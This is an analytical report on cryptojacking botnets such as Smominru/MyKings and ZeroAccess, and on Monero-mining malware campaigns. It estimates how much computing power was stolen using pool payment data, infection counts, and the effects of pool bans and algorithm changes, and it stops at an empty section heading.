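# Cryptojacking botnets as evidence on stealing computing power at scale

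## How mining on hijacked machines works and how the take is measured

Cryptojacking is the use of other people's computers, without their permission, to mine cryptocurrency. Mining is repetitive calculation that a cryptocurrency's network rewards with new coins. The hardware and electricity for mining are expensive, and cryptojackers make their victims pay for both. Some cryptojackers install malware that mines until someone removes it. Others put a script in a web page that mines in a visitor's browser while the page is open. Many infected machines under one operator's control form a botnet, and the larger mining botnets have included hundreds of thousands of machines.

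Cryptojackers have to tell somebody where to send their earnings, and the payments leave a record that outsiders can read. Researchers can use this record to estimate how much computing power the cryptojackers stole, which people who steal computing power do not normally disclose.

### How a hijacked machine earns money

The thief first has to get a program onto the machine, for example through a malicious email attachment or an unpatched server. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, examined about 1.2 million samples of mining malware and found that many campaigns then simply download a stock open-source mining program, the kind a hobbyist would use, and start it with the thief's details filled in.

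A mining pool is a service that combines many miners' work and splits the reward among them. The mining program connects to the pool and identifies itself with a wallet, which is the address to which the coins go, or with an email address or user name. It collects a piece of work, sends back results and asks for more. The pool credits the account and pays out from time to time. The slides for *Botcoin* (2014), the first large study of Bitcoin-mining botnets, by Huang, Dharmdasani and colleagues, use nearly the same diagram for honest and criminal mining. In the criminal version, the wallet is different and the hardware and energy cost the criminal nothing.

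Biasini, Brumaghin and colleagues, writing for the security group Talos in early 2018, described mining as a largely hands-off business in which the operator infects more machines if the number working drops. The main difficulty is that mining pools may ban a wallet that hundreds of machines use at once. Some operators therefore route their machines through a proxy, a go-between server that makes the whole botnet look to the pool like one strong miner.

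### Proof of work and hash rate

A blockchain is a shared ledger of transactions that grows one block at a time. Under proof of work, miners compete to add the next block. A miner takes a proposed block, attaches an arbitrary number and runs both through a hash function, a formula whose output looks random. If the output falls below a target, the miner adds the block and receives new coins as a reward. If it doesn't, the miner changes the number and tries again. There is no known shortcut for finding a winning number, but checking one takes a single calculation.

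Suppose the outputs run from 0 to 999,999,999 and the target is 10,000. Each guess then has a one in 100,000 chance of finding a block. A PC that makes 500 guesses a second has a hash rate of 500 H/s and finds a block every 200 seconds on average. If 99 identical PCs join, the 100 PCs together make 50,000 guesses a second and would find a block every two seconds, so the network's software lowers the target to 100, which brings the average back to 200 seconds. The network still issues coins at the original rate, but each PC now gets a hundredth of them and finds a block about once every five and a half hours on average.

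Huang and colleagues estimate that a lone Bitcoin miner on a real network would wait more than a century to find a result that beats the network's target. A pool avoids this wait by setting an easier target of its own. With a pool target of 1,000,000 in the example, the PC finds a qualifying result, known as a share, about every two seconds. About one share in 10,000 also beats the network's target, and the pool then collects the reward and divides it according to the shares each miner has sent in. Shares are hard to fake because producing them requires the guessing, so a pool's payments are a fairly direct measure of computation done.

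### From Bitcoin to Monero

In Bitcoin's first years, an ordinary processor was enough for mining. Miners then moved to graphics cards, to reprogrammable chips and finally to ASICs, which are chips designed for one task, according to *SoK*, a survey of cryptojacking research (Tekiner, Acar and colleagues, 2021). An ASIC system running at 13 TH/s (13 trillion guesses a second) does the work of 1.3 million desktop PCs running at 10 MH/s (10 million guesses a second) each.

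The *Botcoin* team collected about 2,000 mining programs and identified ten botnets. Together, these botnets earned more than 4,000 bitcoins in about two years, worth only about $118,000 when the mining pools paid them out. One botnet, BMControl, earned about 3,000 of those bitcoins in a year. Mining on one of the researchers' own processors would have earned $0.20 a day at the start of the study period and $0.002 a day by the end.

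ZeroAccess was a much bigger botnet that made most of its money from click fraud, the faking of clicks on paid advertisements. Estimates of its mining show how much results can differ between two methods. Symantec (2013) infected some old office computers with the malware and measured their power use. Each machine mined at 1.5 MH/s, enough to earn 41 cents a year. At that rate, 1.9 million bots would earn $2,165 a day and add $560,887 a day to their victims' electricity bills. *Back Channels and BitCoins* (Wyke, 2013) assumed 500,000 machines mining at 4 MH/s each.

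Wyke's figures work out to about 64 bitcoins a day and Symantec's to about 17, although Symantec assumed a higher total hash rate. Wyke presumably used an earlier, lower mining difficulty. Huang and colleagues traced payments of 486 bitcoins in a year, or 1.3 a day, so the estimates for the same botnet differ by a factor of nearly fifty. The two larger estimates are close to upper limits because they assume every machine mines at full speed around the clock, while the traced payments are a minimum because the researchers had found only one of the botnet's wallets.

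In April 2013 the operators pushed out an update that removed the miner, according to CoinDesk's *Why ZeroAccess botnet stopped bitcoin mining* (2013). Even on Symantec's assumptions, the botnet's nearly two million PCs would have had 2.85 TH/s, less than 0.3% of the Bitcoin network, which had passed 1,000 TH/s by that autumn. Nobody outside the operation knows why the mining stopped, but Symantec researcher Vikram Thakur thought the most likely reason was that click fraud paid better. Wyke's figures support this explanation, with $90,000 to $200,000 a day from clicks against at most about $13,000 from mining.

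Some botnets tried Litecoin, a Bitcoin offshoot with a different hash function, but the lasting choice was Monero, launched in 2014. Its first algorithm, CryptoNight, needed fast memory as well as arithmetic. Ordinary processors have such memory built in, so specialised chips lost much of their advantage. Monero also conceals who pays whom. Among the samples that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil could date, 281 were for Monero and 223 for Bitcoin in 2014; a year later the counts were about 1,600 and 115. The number of users targeted by miners also rose, from about 205,000 in 2013 to 701,000 in 2014, according to Kaspersky (2017), which counts only its own customers and doesn't separate the currencies.

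Bitcoin's ledger is public, so *Botcoin* could trace coins from pool to wallet and often on to an exchange. Monero's privacy prevents such tracing. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil instead extracted wallet addresses from malware and looked up each wallet's earnings in the statistics that many pools publish. The evidence on Monero botnets therefore depends heavily on these pool statistics.

ASICs eventually threatened Monero too, and its developers responded by changing the algorithm in April 2018, October 2018 and March 2019. After each change, mining malware also stopped earning unless its operators updated it. In November 2019 the developers went further and adopted RandomX. Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019) describes its central idea as randomised execution, in which the miner has to run a series of random instructions instead of one fixed formula. The instructions include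 whole-number and decimal arithmetic, and branches, where the next step depends on an earlier result. This is meant to deter ASICs, because a chip that does all this well is more or less a general-purpose processor.

RandomX needs a little over 2 GiB of memory to run at full speed. It can run in 256 MiB, but on one laptop processor in the developers' tables that cuts the rate from 1,700 H/s to 350 H/s. An early version of the RandomX documentation said that so much memory is hard to hide on an infected computer, that many small internet-connected devices don't have it, and that mining in a web page becomes nearly impossible. The developers also expected graphics cards to do poorly. Their rough upper estimate for the AMD Vega 56 card was 1,200 H/s, about the same as a quad-core processor.

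### From coins to computing power

The sums that turn payments into computing power are short. Let *c* be the coins that pools pay to an operation's wallets in a day, *C* all the coins that the network issues that day, *H* the network's hash rate and *N* the number of hijacked machines. Then:

- share of the network = *c* / *C*
- hash rate of the operation = share × *H*
- yield per machine = hash rate of the operation / *N*

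*H* is calculated from the difficulty rather than measured directly. It equals the average number of guesses a block takes divided by the average time between blocks. In the example with 100 PCs, 10 million guesses over 200 seconds gives 50,000 H/s. Monero's target is about one block every two minutes. Because pools pay in lumps, keep a small fee and have lucky and unlucky days, an average over several weeks is more reliable than a single day's figure.

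Suppose the wallets of a hypothetical botnet of 20,000 machines receive 3 coins a day, on a network that issues 600 coins a day and runs at 2,000 MH/s. The botnet's share is 0.5%, so its hash rate is 10 MH/s, an average of 500 H/s per machine. The operator needs about 6,700 machine-days to earn one coin. If a computer of the same type reaches 1,000 H/s when it only mines, the operator is getting half of what the hardware could produce. These figures are not enough to determine why. The operator may be throttling the miner (running it below full capacity to avoid notice), the owners may switch their machines off at night, or half of the 20,000 may no longer be infected.

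In early 2018, Biasini and colleagues at Talos reported on an attacker mining at about 350,000 H/s, which an online calculator converted to 2.24 Monero a day, then worth $704. They assumed a typical PC manages 125 H/s. At that speed the attacker had the equivalent of 2,800 PCs, each earning 0.0008 Monero a day, or 25 cents, which matches the figure they gave for an average machine. Nobody counted the actual machines, but the attacker had broken in through a flaw in Oracle WebLogic, which runs on servers, so there were probably fewer than 2,800, each faster than a typical PC.

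The same paper extrapolates from its 25 cents to botnets of millions of machines and gets a theoretical income of more than $100 million a year. That multiplication works only while the botnet is small compared with the network, because the day's coins are fixed and the botnet's own guesses are part of *H*. A botnet that matched all the other miners combined would get half the coins, and each of its machines would earn half what a single PC joining the network could have earned before the botnet arrived.

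Hash rates also mean little unless the algorithm is stated. In the RandomX benchmarks, an Intel i7-8550U processor does 200 H/s on the last version of CryptoNight and 1,700 H/s on RandomX, because the two algorithms compute each guess differently. Hardware has also improved, and test results that the developer SChernykh gathered in January 2026 include a 12-core desktop processor at about 16,160 H/s. Comparing a botnet from 2018 with one from 2026 therefore requires converting their hash rates into equivalent numbers of a stated type of machine.

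### Where the numbers mislead

The least reliable term is usually *N*, the average number of machines mining at the same moment, which published reports seldom give. Infection counts grow with every new victim but rarely shrink when someone wipes a disk. In a Sophos count reported by SecurityWeek, ZeroAccess had more than 9 million installations but only a little over 1 million active machines. Dividing the take by installations instead of active machines would make the yield per machine look about nine times too small. Defenders can get a better count by sinkholing, or redirecting a botnet's traffic to their own servers, but they often see internet addresses rather than machines. A home computer whose address changes may therefore be counted several times, while an office that shares one address may be counted once.

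Estimates based on payments are mostly too low, because researchers can add up only the wallets they know about, and they mostly learn of a wallet by catching malware that carries it. Some pools also publish no payment data. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found 4,980 email addresses that malware used to log in to one such pool, minergate, but could not estimate what any of them had earned. Private pools don't publish payments either. In the Bitcoin period, one pool operator recalled a botnet that had earned at least 10,000 bitcoins, more than twice the total the *Botcoin* team could document, but the researchers never found its wallet.

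Some stolen computation earns nothing. When Monero changes its algorithm, an outdated miner keeps running on the victim's machine while the pool rejects its results, so payments understate the computing taken as well as the money. Payments could also overstate the theft if a thief mined on his own computer using the same wallet. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.

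Totals in dollars are the least comparable. Monero rose from $13 in January 2017 to more than $300 a year later, so a criminal who waited to sell could earn many times more for the same work. In Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil's list of the top campaigns, one had mined 32,886 Monero, worth $53,000, while another had mined only 22,520 Monero, worth $5 million, or about a hundred times as much. Those values use the exchange rate on the day of each payment where the pool gave a date, and $54 a coin where it didn't. Monero's ledger doesn't show when the criminals sold their coins, or whether they have sold them yet.

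## Smominru: half a million Windows machines

Smominru is a botnet that mines Monero on Windows computers. The main account of its early period is *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators* (2018) by Proofpoint, a security company that had followed the botnet since the end of May 2017. Proofpoint had both a count of infected machines and the payments to the operators' wallets, which is enough to estimate the yield per machine. Other security companies call the botnet MyKings or DarkCloud and trace it back to 2016.

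### Spread and size

Smominru spread mainly with EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers through a flaw in how they share files over a network. The US National Security Agency allegedly developed EternalBlue, and a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked it in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a patch the month before, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

Another Monero botnet, Adylkuzz, was already using the same flaw. In May 2017 Proofpoint's researchers put a vulnerable computer online, hoping to catch the ransomware WannaCry, which also spread with EternalBlue. Adylkuzz infected the machine within 20 minutes, and did so again each time they repeated the test. According to SC Magazine, the researchers found wallets that had been receiving Adylkuzz's Monero since April 24 and held about $43,000. Proofpoint thought Smominru was about twice as large as Adylkuzz, judging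 by hash rate.

Proofpoint worked with abuse.ch and the Shadowserver Foundation, two groups that track malware, to sinkhole part of the Smominru botnet. They counted more than 526,000 infected Windows hosts, with the largest numbers in Russia, India and Taiwan. Proofpoint believed most were servers.

The operators had mined about 8,900 XMR by then, worth $2.8 million to $3.6 million at that week's prices. They were adding roughly 24 XMR a day, or $8,500. Some press reports got the rate wrong. IBTimes UK's *What is Smominru?* (2018), for example, gave it as 24 XMR a week. At that rate, the botnet would have needed seven years to mine 8,900 XMR.

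### The yield per machine

The first step is to find the botnet's share of all new Monero. At the time, each block's reward was about 1/524,288 of the coins not yet issued from a planned 18.4 million. About 15.6 million were already in circulation, so the reward was about 5.4 XMR. The network added about 720 blocks a day, so it issued about 3,900 XMR daily.

The network's hash rate was rising so fast that the month matters. HackerNoon, a technology site, published an analysis in March 2018 that puts it at 60 MH/s in March 2017 and above 750 MH/s by February 2018. The mining calculator that Biasini and colleagues at Talos used in January 2018 gives a figure in between. It converted 350,000 H/s into 2.24 XMR a day, which implies a network of about 610 MH/s. The yield then follows:

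- share of the network = 24 / 3,900 = 0.62%
- hash rate of the botnet = 0.62% × 610 MH/s = about 3.75 MH/s
- yield per counted host = 3.75 MH/s / 526,000 = about 7 H/s

Using February's 750 MH/s instead would raise the result only to about 9 H/s. Biasini and colleagues assumed that a typical PC manages 125 H/s, so each counted host delivered about 6% of that rate. The whole botnet matched the output of about 30,000 typical PCs mining around the clock.

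Dividing Smominru's daily income by what one PC could earn gives nearly the same answer without using the network's hash rate. Palo Alto Networks estimated in early 2018 that a normal PC could earn about 25 cents a day mining Monero. At that rate, Smominru's $8,500 a day equals the earnings of 34,000 PCs. Spread across all the counted hosts, it is 1.6 cents each.

### Why the yield was so low

The operators may have had wallets that Proofpoint didn't know about, but these are unlikely to explain much of the gap. If all 526,000 hosts had mined at the rate of a typical PC, the botnet would have had about 66 MH/s, more than a tenth of the Monero network's hash rate, and would have earned about 420 XMR a day. Proofpoint would have had to miss wallets receiving nearly 400 XMR a day.

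Overcounting is a better explanation. A sinkhole counts every machine that contacts it while it is running, including those whose owners clean them the next day. Proofpoint didn't say how long its count ran or how it handled machines whose internet addresses changed. *Mykings jumps on the Corona train* (Szappanos, 2020), an analysis for the security company Sophos, gives the best evidence on the size of this effect. The botnet then had about 40,000 machines at any one time, but it had infected more than 175,000 since the start of the year, over four times as many. The ratio was even larger at Bondnet, a smaller Monero botnet that Akamai describes. Its operator had broken into more than 15,000 machines, of which about 2,000 were active on a given day. Bondnet's income of around $1,000 a day comes to 50 cents per active machine, but only 7 cents if divided among all 15,000.

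Later figures for Smominru also suggest overcounting. In late 2019, Szappanos's *MyKings* put the botnet at about 45,000 hosts mining nearly 5 XMR a day. Monero was by then issuing only about 1,500 XMR a day, so the botnet was mining about 0.3% of new coins. Since January 2018, the host count had fallen by more than 90%, but the botnet's share of new coins had fallen by only about half. The comparison is rough because Sophos counted the infections it could observe rather than running a sinkhole, and because many of the botnet's strongest competitors had since left the network.

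Some infected machines weren't mining at all. One of the miners that Szappanos examined shut itself down on any computer with fewer than two processors, apparently because such a machine wasn't worth using. Mining could also start long after an attack. In Darktrace's *Botnets*, a server at an educational organisation showed signs of attack on March 6, 2023, but didn't begin mining until May 27. Rival botnets also took machines from one another. Smominru's software removed other groups' malware and closed the network ports they might use to get back in.

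The machines that did mine often had little processing power. Harpaz (2019), in *The Massive Propagation Of The Smominru Botnet*, found that the victims were mainly small servers with one to four processor cores. A server's normal workload also leaves less of the processor for a miner. Harpaz studied the botnet for the security company Guardicore a year and a half after Proofpoint's count, but the two companies describe similar victims.

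Throttling could account for a further factor of about three. According to NSFOCUS's *Botnet Trend Report-12*, cryptominers hide by holding processor use to 30–40%. It is unclear whether Smominru's operators did this in 2018. Proofpoint warned that infected servers would run "much closer to capacity", which suggests little throttling, but it described this as a likely effect and gave no measurements.

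Together, these explanations are large enough to account for the gap. If the ratio Szappanos found in 2020 also held in January 2018, about 120,000 machines were infected at any one time and each produced about 31 H/s. If the miners used 35% of the processor, the same machines could have reached about 90 H/s at full speed. That isn't far below a typical PC, and small, busy servers could easily explain the difference. The ratio may be too high for Proofpoint's count, since Szappanos's total built up over about five months and the sinkhole probably ran for a much shorter time. In that case, idle infections and weak hardware would have to explain more of the gap.

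### The ban and the falling income

Proofpoint asked MineXMR, the mining pool Smominru used, to ban the botnet's wallet. MineXMR banned the wallet several days after the sinkholing began. The operators registered new domains and started mining to a new wallet at the same pool. Proofpoint lists the old wallet as in use until January 13, 2018 and the new one from January 14, so the ban seems to have interrupted payments only briefly.

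But the botnet's hash rate recovered to only two thirds of its earlier level, and Proofpoint concluded that the operators had apparently lost control of a third of the botnet. The sinkhole is a more likely cause than the ban, because a machine that could no longer reach its operators would never have received the new wallet address. Its miner would have kept sending work to an account that no longer paid. Patrick Wheeler, Proofpoint's director of threat intelligence, told Threatpost that Smominru stood out for its resilience as well as its size and profitability.

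Later bans did no lasting damage either. Szappanos found that by 2019, pools usually ended up suspending the botnet's wallets. The operators moved one suspended wallet to another pool, where it collected about 200 XMR, worth $10,400. In 2020 they were setting up a way to change the wallet on infected machines without replacing the mining program.

The 24 XMR a day that Proofpoint reported was already well below the botnet's earlier income. Spread over the eight months since the end of May 2017, 8,900 XMR comes to about 36 a day. This slightly overstates the average, because the first wallet was in use before May. The separate wallets show that income had risen before it fell:

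| Wallet in use | XMR mined | XMR per day |
|---|---|---|
| Before May to September 2017 | 2,000 | 16 or less |
| September 2017 to January 13, 2018 | about 6,800 | 51 to 65 |
| From January 14, 2018 | not stated | probably about 24 |

The botnet must have grown faster than the network over the summer and autumn, but by January the network was growing faster. When other miners join, a botnet that doesn't grow gets a smaller share of each day's coins. At 3.75 MH/s, Smominru would have had about 6% of the network's hash rate in March 2017 but only 0.5% in February 2018.

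This effect and the loss of a third of the botnet are enough to explain the drop. The HackerNoon figures imply that the network was doubling about every three months. That growth would have cut an unchanged botnet's income from about 58 XMR a day in the middle of the second wallet's period to about 34 in late January. Losing a third of the hash rate would reduce it to about 23, very close to Proofpoint's figure of 24. Proofpoint didn't specify whether its figure came from before or after the ban, but this calculation suggests it was after. If so, the yield before the ban was nearer 11 H/s per counted host, which is still less than a tenth of a typical PC's rate.

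Much of the new competition probably came from specialised chips. When Monero changed its algorithm in April 2018, more than half of the network's hash rate disappeared at once. The HackerNoon analysis had predicted a sudden and lasting drop if manufacturers were secretly mining with such chips. Any botnet operator who updated the miners in time would have roughly doubled their share of the coins.

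### The botnet as MyKings

In 2019 Guardicore gained access to one of the operators' main servers, which stored details of their victims. Harpaz reported that the botnet infected 90,000 machines in August of that year, at a rate of 4,700 a day. The machines were on more than 4,900 networks, and the worst affected network, at an Italian healthcare provider, had 65 infected hosts. Just over 200 of the machines had more than eight cores, and one had 32. The operators therefore controlled very few powerful computers, even though their victims included universities, medical firms and security companies.

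Computerworld's *Secrets of latest Smominru botnet variant revealed in new attack* (2019) attributes 55% of the infections to Windows Server 2008 and 30% to the desktop system Windows 7. But a few months later, Szappanos found Windows 7 on more than 70% of infected hosts. The two companies may have seen different parts of the botnet, or one of them may have misclassified machines, since Windows 7 and one release of Server 2008 share an internal version number. Proofpoint's belief that most of the machines were servers is therefore plausible but not settled.

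A quarter of the victims in Guardicore's data were infected more than once. Harpaz explained that they had removed the malware without fixing the weakness that let it in. The operators also guessed weak passwords on database servers and remote-access services, so a machine with the EternalBlue patch could still be infected.

Harpaz gave no figure for how long an infection lasted, but dividing the number of machines infected at one time by the number of new infections a day gives an estimate. With the 45,000 hosts that Szappanos counted and Guardicore's 4,700 infections a day, the average infection lasted between nine and ten days. The 2020 figures give a much longer time. If 40,000 machines were infected at any one time and about 135,000 others passed through the botnet in five months, each stayed about six weeks in total.

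Repeat infections probably explain part of the difference. The daily rate adds up to about 146,000 infections in August, well above the 90,000 machines, so it presumably includes reinfections. The 2020 total seems to count each machine once. The nine-day estimate will also be too short if Sophos saw only part of the botnet. On either estimate, the operators had to keep breaking into new machines just to maintain the botnet's size.

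By late 2019, mining earned the botnet about $300 a day, down from $8,500 in January 2018. The fall in Monero's price caused part of the drop, but the botnet was also mining only about a fifth as many coins. At $300 a day, mining would earn about $110,000 a year.

The botnet's other income may have been far larger. Avast's *The King is Dead, Long Live MyKings! (Part 1 of 2)* (2021) found that more than $24.7 million had passed through Bitcoin, Ethereum and Dogecoin wallets connected with the botnet since 2019. According to The Record, Bitcoin accounted for about $6.6 million and Ethereum for about $7.4 million, which leaves more than $10 million for Dogecoin. Much of the money seems to have come from a program that monitors the victim's clipboard and, when the victim copies a wallet address to make a payment, replaces it with one of the operators' addresses.

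Szappanos had dismissed this clipboard theft in 2019 because the 49 wallet addresses he knew of had never received more than a few dollars. Avast later collected more than 1,300. It believed that some of the $24.7 million came from mining, since the miners and the clipboard program sometimes shared wallets, and it cautioned that some of the money might have nothing to do with MyKings. The total therefore can't show how much computing power was stolen. Still, if mining continued at anything like the 2019 rate, it brought in a small part of the botnet's income. ZeroAccess had likewise earned much more from click fraud than from mining Bitcoin.

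MyKings has remained active since then. Darktrace, a security company, saw infections among its customers from August 2022 to August 2023. OffSeq's *Statistics Report on Malware Targeting Windows Database Servers in Q2 2025*, a summary of research by the South Korean security company AhnLab, lists MyKings among the malware used in attacks that quarter. The summary doesn't give the botnet's size. Darktrace put the total at over 520,000 infections worldwide, but this figure probably comes from Proofpoint's January 2018 count, which it nearly matches.

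## What 2,235 Monero campaigns earned

Smominru is a single, unusually large botnet. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil measured Monero-mining malware as a whole, using wallet addresses found in malware and the mining pools' payment statistics.

### From files to campaigns

The study began with about 4.5 million files dating from 2007 to early 2019. Most of the mining malware came from VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs, and the security company Palo Alto Networks. The researchers generally treated a file as malware if at least ten antivirus products flagged it, and as a miner if it showed signs of mining, such as contacting a mining pool. About a million files passed both tests. Another 213,000 were helper programs, such as those that download a miner. The researchers found 16,050 different wallets, email addresses and other pool logins, in only about 104,000 files.

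The researchers then linked files that shared a wallet, a parent program, a download address, a proxy or a disguised name for a mining pool. They counted each cluster of linked files as one campaign. They didn't link files merely because they used the same free mining program or spread through the same rented botnet, since unrelated criminals often share these. They also excluded 14 wallets that collect donations for the developers of mining software.

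A campaign doesn't necessarily correspond to one criminal. Two customers of the same rental service could be grouped into one campaign if the researchers didn't recognise the service, and an operator who kept wallets and servers strictly separate would appear as several campaigns.

### A few campaigns took most of the coins

The researchers found payments of 740,927 XMR to 2,235 Monero campaigns. This was worth about $58 million and made up 4.37% of all Monero in circulation. This figure excludes earnings from mining in web pages. Ten campaigns took 441,305 XMR, or about 60% of the total. The largest, which the researchers named Freebuf, took 163,756 XMR.

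| XMR mined | Campaigns | Share of campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 2,013 | 90.1% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 154 | 6.9% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 53 | 2.4% |
| Over 10,000 | 15 | 0.7% |

The study's text says that 99% of campaigns earned less than 100 XMR, but these counts from its table give 90%. The 99% figure would be correct for campaigns that earned less than 10,000 XMR. The 15 campaigns that earned more than that must have taken between 66% and 74% of all the coins the campaigns earned.

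Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil conclude that a small number of wealthy actors monopolise the business. That is true of the coins mined, but less clearly of the computing power used. Five of the ten largest campaigns started between August 2014 and January 2015. They mined 145,000 XMR, worth $551,000 at the study's exchange rates, or less than $4 a coin. The other five mined 296,000 XMR at an average of about $120 a coin.

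Early coins also took far fewer guesses to mine. The network's growth between March 2017 and February 2018 alone made each coin more than twelve times as hard to mine. A campaign that earned 20,000 XMR in the early years may well have used less computing power than one that earned 2,000 XMR in 2018.

### Unit 42 and the hijacked share of the network

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, had published a similar count in mid-2018. *The Rise of the Cryptocurrency Miners* covers 629,126 malware samples, more than 530,000 of which targeted Monero, according to SecurityWeek. The samples contained 2,341 Monero wallets, which had received 798,613 XMR, about 5% of the coins in circulation.

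The earlier count is the higher one, which is odd because a wallet's total payments can't fall. The two counts agree almost to the coin for several wallets, but for the two richest, Unit 42 found about 168,000 XMR and the later study about 158,000. The two teams queried somewhat different pools, and some pools may have discarded old records in the meantime.

The counts aren't independent, though, because Palo Alto Networks supplied about 629,000 of the later study's files, presumably much the same set that the earlier study used. The agreement between the counts suggests that the pool lookups were reliable, but both teams could have missed the same malware.

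The dollar values differ far more than the coin counts. Unit 42 gives $143.75 million at $180 a coin in one place and $175 million in another, which implies about $219 a coin. CoinDesk's *Crypto Mining Malware Has Netted Nearly 5% of All Monero, Says Research* (2019) valued the later study's preliminary total, 4.32% of the supply, at less than $40 million.

Unit 42 also checked how fast the wallets were mining at the time. The total was 19.5 MH/s, equal to about 156,000 PCs mining around the clock at the 125 H/s that Biasini and colleagues assumed for a typical PC. This rate measures stolen computing power better than lifetime earnings do, because all the guesses come from the same period.

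Unit 42 put this at about 2% of the Monero network, which is probably too low. That share implies a network hash rate of about 1,000 MH/s, but the news site CryptoGlobe (2018) reported that the rate fell from just over that level to about 270 MH/s after Monero changed its algorithm in April 2018. Unit 42's income figure also suggests a higher share. The wallets were earning $30,443 a day, or about 138 XMR at the roughly $220 a coin that the post mostly uses. That was about 4% of the roughly 3,300 XMR the network issued each day. A 4% share implies a network hash rate of about 470 MH/s, which is plausible as a partial recovery from the April drop.

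Of the ten wallets mining fastest in 2018, only one was also among the ten that had earned the most, according to Unit 42. It belonged to Freebuf and was mining at about 311,000 H/s, equal to roughly 2,500 typical PCs.

### How many machines were behind a wallet

Pools don't normally disclose how many machines mine to a wallet, so neither count can give a yield per machine. MineXMR made an exception for two Freebuf wallets that it banned in October 2018, after Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil had reported them. It told the researchers how many internet (IP) addresses had connected to each:

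| Freebuf wallet | IP addresses | XMR mined | XMR per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5,352 | 362.6 | 0.068 |
| Second | 8,099 | 1,283.7 | 0.159 |
| Both | 13,451 | 1,646.3 | 0.122 |

These coins are only 1% of Freebuf's total. Multiplying the machine count by a hundred would be wrong, because most of Freebuf's other coins probably took less work to mine.

An address also isn't the same as a machine. According to *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016), changing addresses begin to distort counts that run for more than a day. Böck, Levin and colleagues, in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, give a way to estimate the effect. If an address lasts *d* days and the count runs for *T* days, then:

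- expected addresses per machine = 1 + *T* / *d*

A machine that changes address every 30 days would appear under seven addresses in a 180-day count, so counting addresses can greatly overstate a botnet's size. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) recorded 919,518 addresses for the Mozi botnet over eight months but only about 17,000 to 21,000 bots a day, although part of that gap comes from machines joining and leaving.

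For one campaign, USA-138, which had earned about 7,000 XMR, the hash rate provides a check on the address count. Unit 42's list puts the campaign's busiest wallet at 1.25 MH/s, and Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found that more than 13,000 addresses had used that wallet at MineXMR. That is at most 96 H/s per address, about three quarters of the typical PC's rate. If every machine had used seven addresses and shared none of them, the machines would have averaged about 670 H/s each. The laptop processor in the RandomX benchmarks reached only 200 H/s on the last version of CryptoNight. So unless the victims were mostly powerful servers, there were probably no more than about two addresses per machine. However, the hash rate is a single reading, while the addresses built up over months.

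The Freebuf wallets averaged roughly 90 H/s per address if they mined most of their coins between the April algorithm change and the October ban. Both campaigns therefore produced far more per address than the 7 to 11 H/s that Smominru produced per counted host. This is probably because a pool records only machines that send in work, which supports the view that many of Smominru's 526,000 hosts contributed little or nothing.

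Even the machines that mined didn't mine all the time. Unit 42 found that the hash rates of several wallets rose and fell once a day. Unit 42 suggested that the malware ran only at certain hours or when the user was away, or that people in one region were switching off their computers in the evening.

### What pool bans achieved

Reporting wallets to pools had mixed results. Some pools refused to act. MineXMR cooperated, but it banned only wallets with many connections, and a proxy can hide those connections. Nearly half of the campaigns had used more than one pool, so many operators already knew of another pool they could use.

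After a ban, Freebuf moved to a pool it had used before. Its payments then fell so far that the researchers described the campaign as nearly turned off. Monero changed its algorithm in the same month, so it is unclear how much of the fall the ban caused. USA-138 also changed pools after a ban, but it continued to receive payments after the algorithm change.

More recent bans have cut income sharply where an operation depended on a few proxies. *Cryptominers' Anatomy* (Dahan, 2025) describes how Akamai used a pool's own rules to get a criminal proxy banned. The proxy had been earning about $26,000 a year. Its hash rate fell from 3.3 MH/s to zero, and the whole campaign's estimated annual income fell from almost $50,000 to $12,000. A smaller campaign without a proxy also stopped mining, but it recovered as soon as Akamai ended the intervention.

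On RandomX, about 1,900 laptops of the type in the developers' benchmarks could produce 3.3 MH/s, at 1,700 H/s each.

### Did algorithm changes stop the campaigns?

Monero changed its algorithm on April 6 and October 18, 2018, and on March 9, 2019, and miners that nobody updated stopped earning. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil write that about 72%, 89% and 96% of campaigns stopped operating at the three changes, respectively, and they propose more frequent changes as a countermeasure.

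The percentages include campaigns that had already ended before each change, so they don't show how many campaigns each change stopped. In the study's table, 27.6% of all 2,235 campaigns were active after the first change, 10.7% after the second and 3.5% after the third. The researchers subtracted these figures from 100%, so a campaign that had ended in 2016 counts as stopped at all three changes.

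A fairer calculation leaves out campaigns that had already ended. About 616 campaigns were active at some point after the April change, and about 240 of them were still active after the October one. So 61% ended during those six months, including any that ended at the October change itself. Of the 240, about two thirds had ended by the March change.

Even these figures are upper limits on what the second and third changes did, because many campaigns would have ended anyway. Of the roughly 1,060 campaigns that started in 2018, at least 450 showed no activity after April 6, so they were active for 14 weeks at most. The April change may have cut some of them short, but others had presumably failed already. Monero's price was also falling. NSFOCUS found that mining attacks generally followed the price and dropped sharply in the second half of 2018.

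The March 2019 figure is the least reliable because the data end in April 2019, and the researchers acknowledge that some operators may not have updated their miners by then.

The evidence that the April 2018 change ended some campaigns is better. Five of the ten largest were last active that month, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Three of those five had earned their coins at an average value of less than $2 each, so they had probably done most of their mining years before. The change seems to have cut off the last machines of botnets that nobody was maintaining. A proper measurement of the effect would start with the campaigns that received payments in the month before a change, and compare how many stopped in the following weeks with how many stop in an ordinary month.

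Operators who did update their miners benefited. CryptoGlobe (2019) reported that the network's hash rate fell from 1,300 MH/s to 210 MH/s after the March change. Specialised chips probably accounted for most of that drop, since the known malware had only a few percent of the network. Once the mining difficulty had adjusted, a botnet that kept its hash rate would have earned about six times as many coins as before.

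The switch to RandomX in November 2019 ended these frequent changes, so botnet operators no longer had to make regular updates. CoinPro's *Monero Under Pressure* reports that the chip maker Bitmain announced a new specialised Monero miner in January 2026 and that Monero's developers have responded with RandomX 2.0. If the network adopts it, hijacked machines will need new mining software too.

### Renting infected machines

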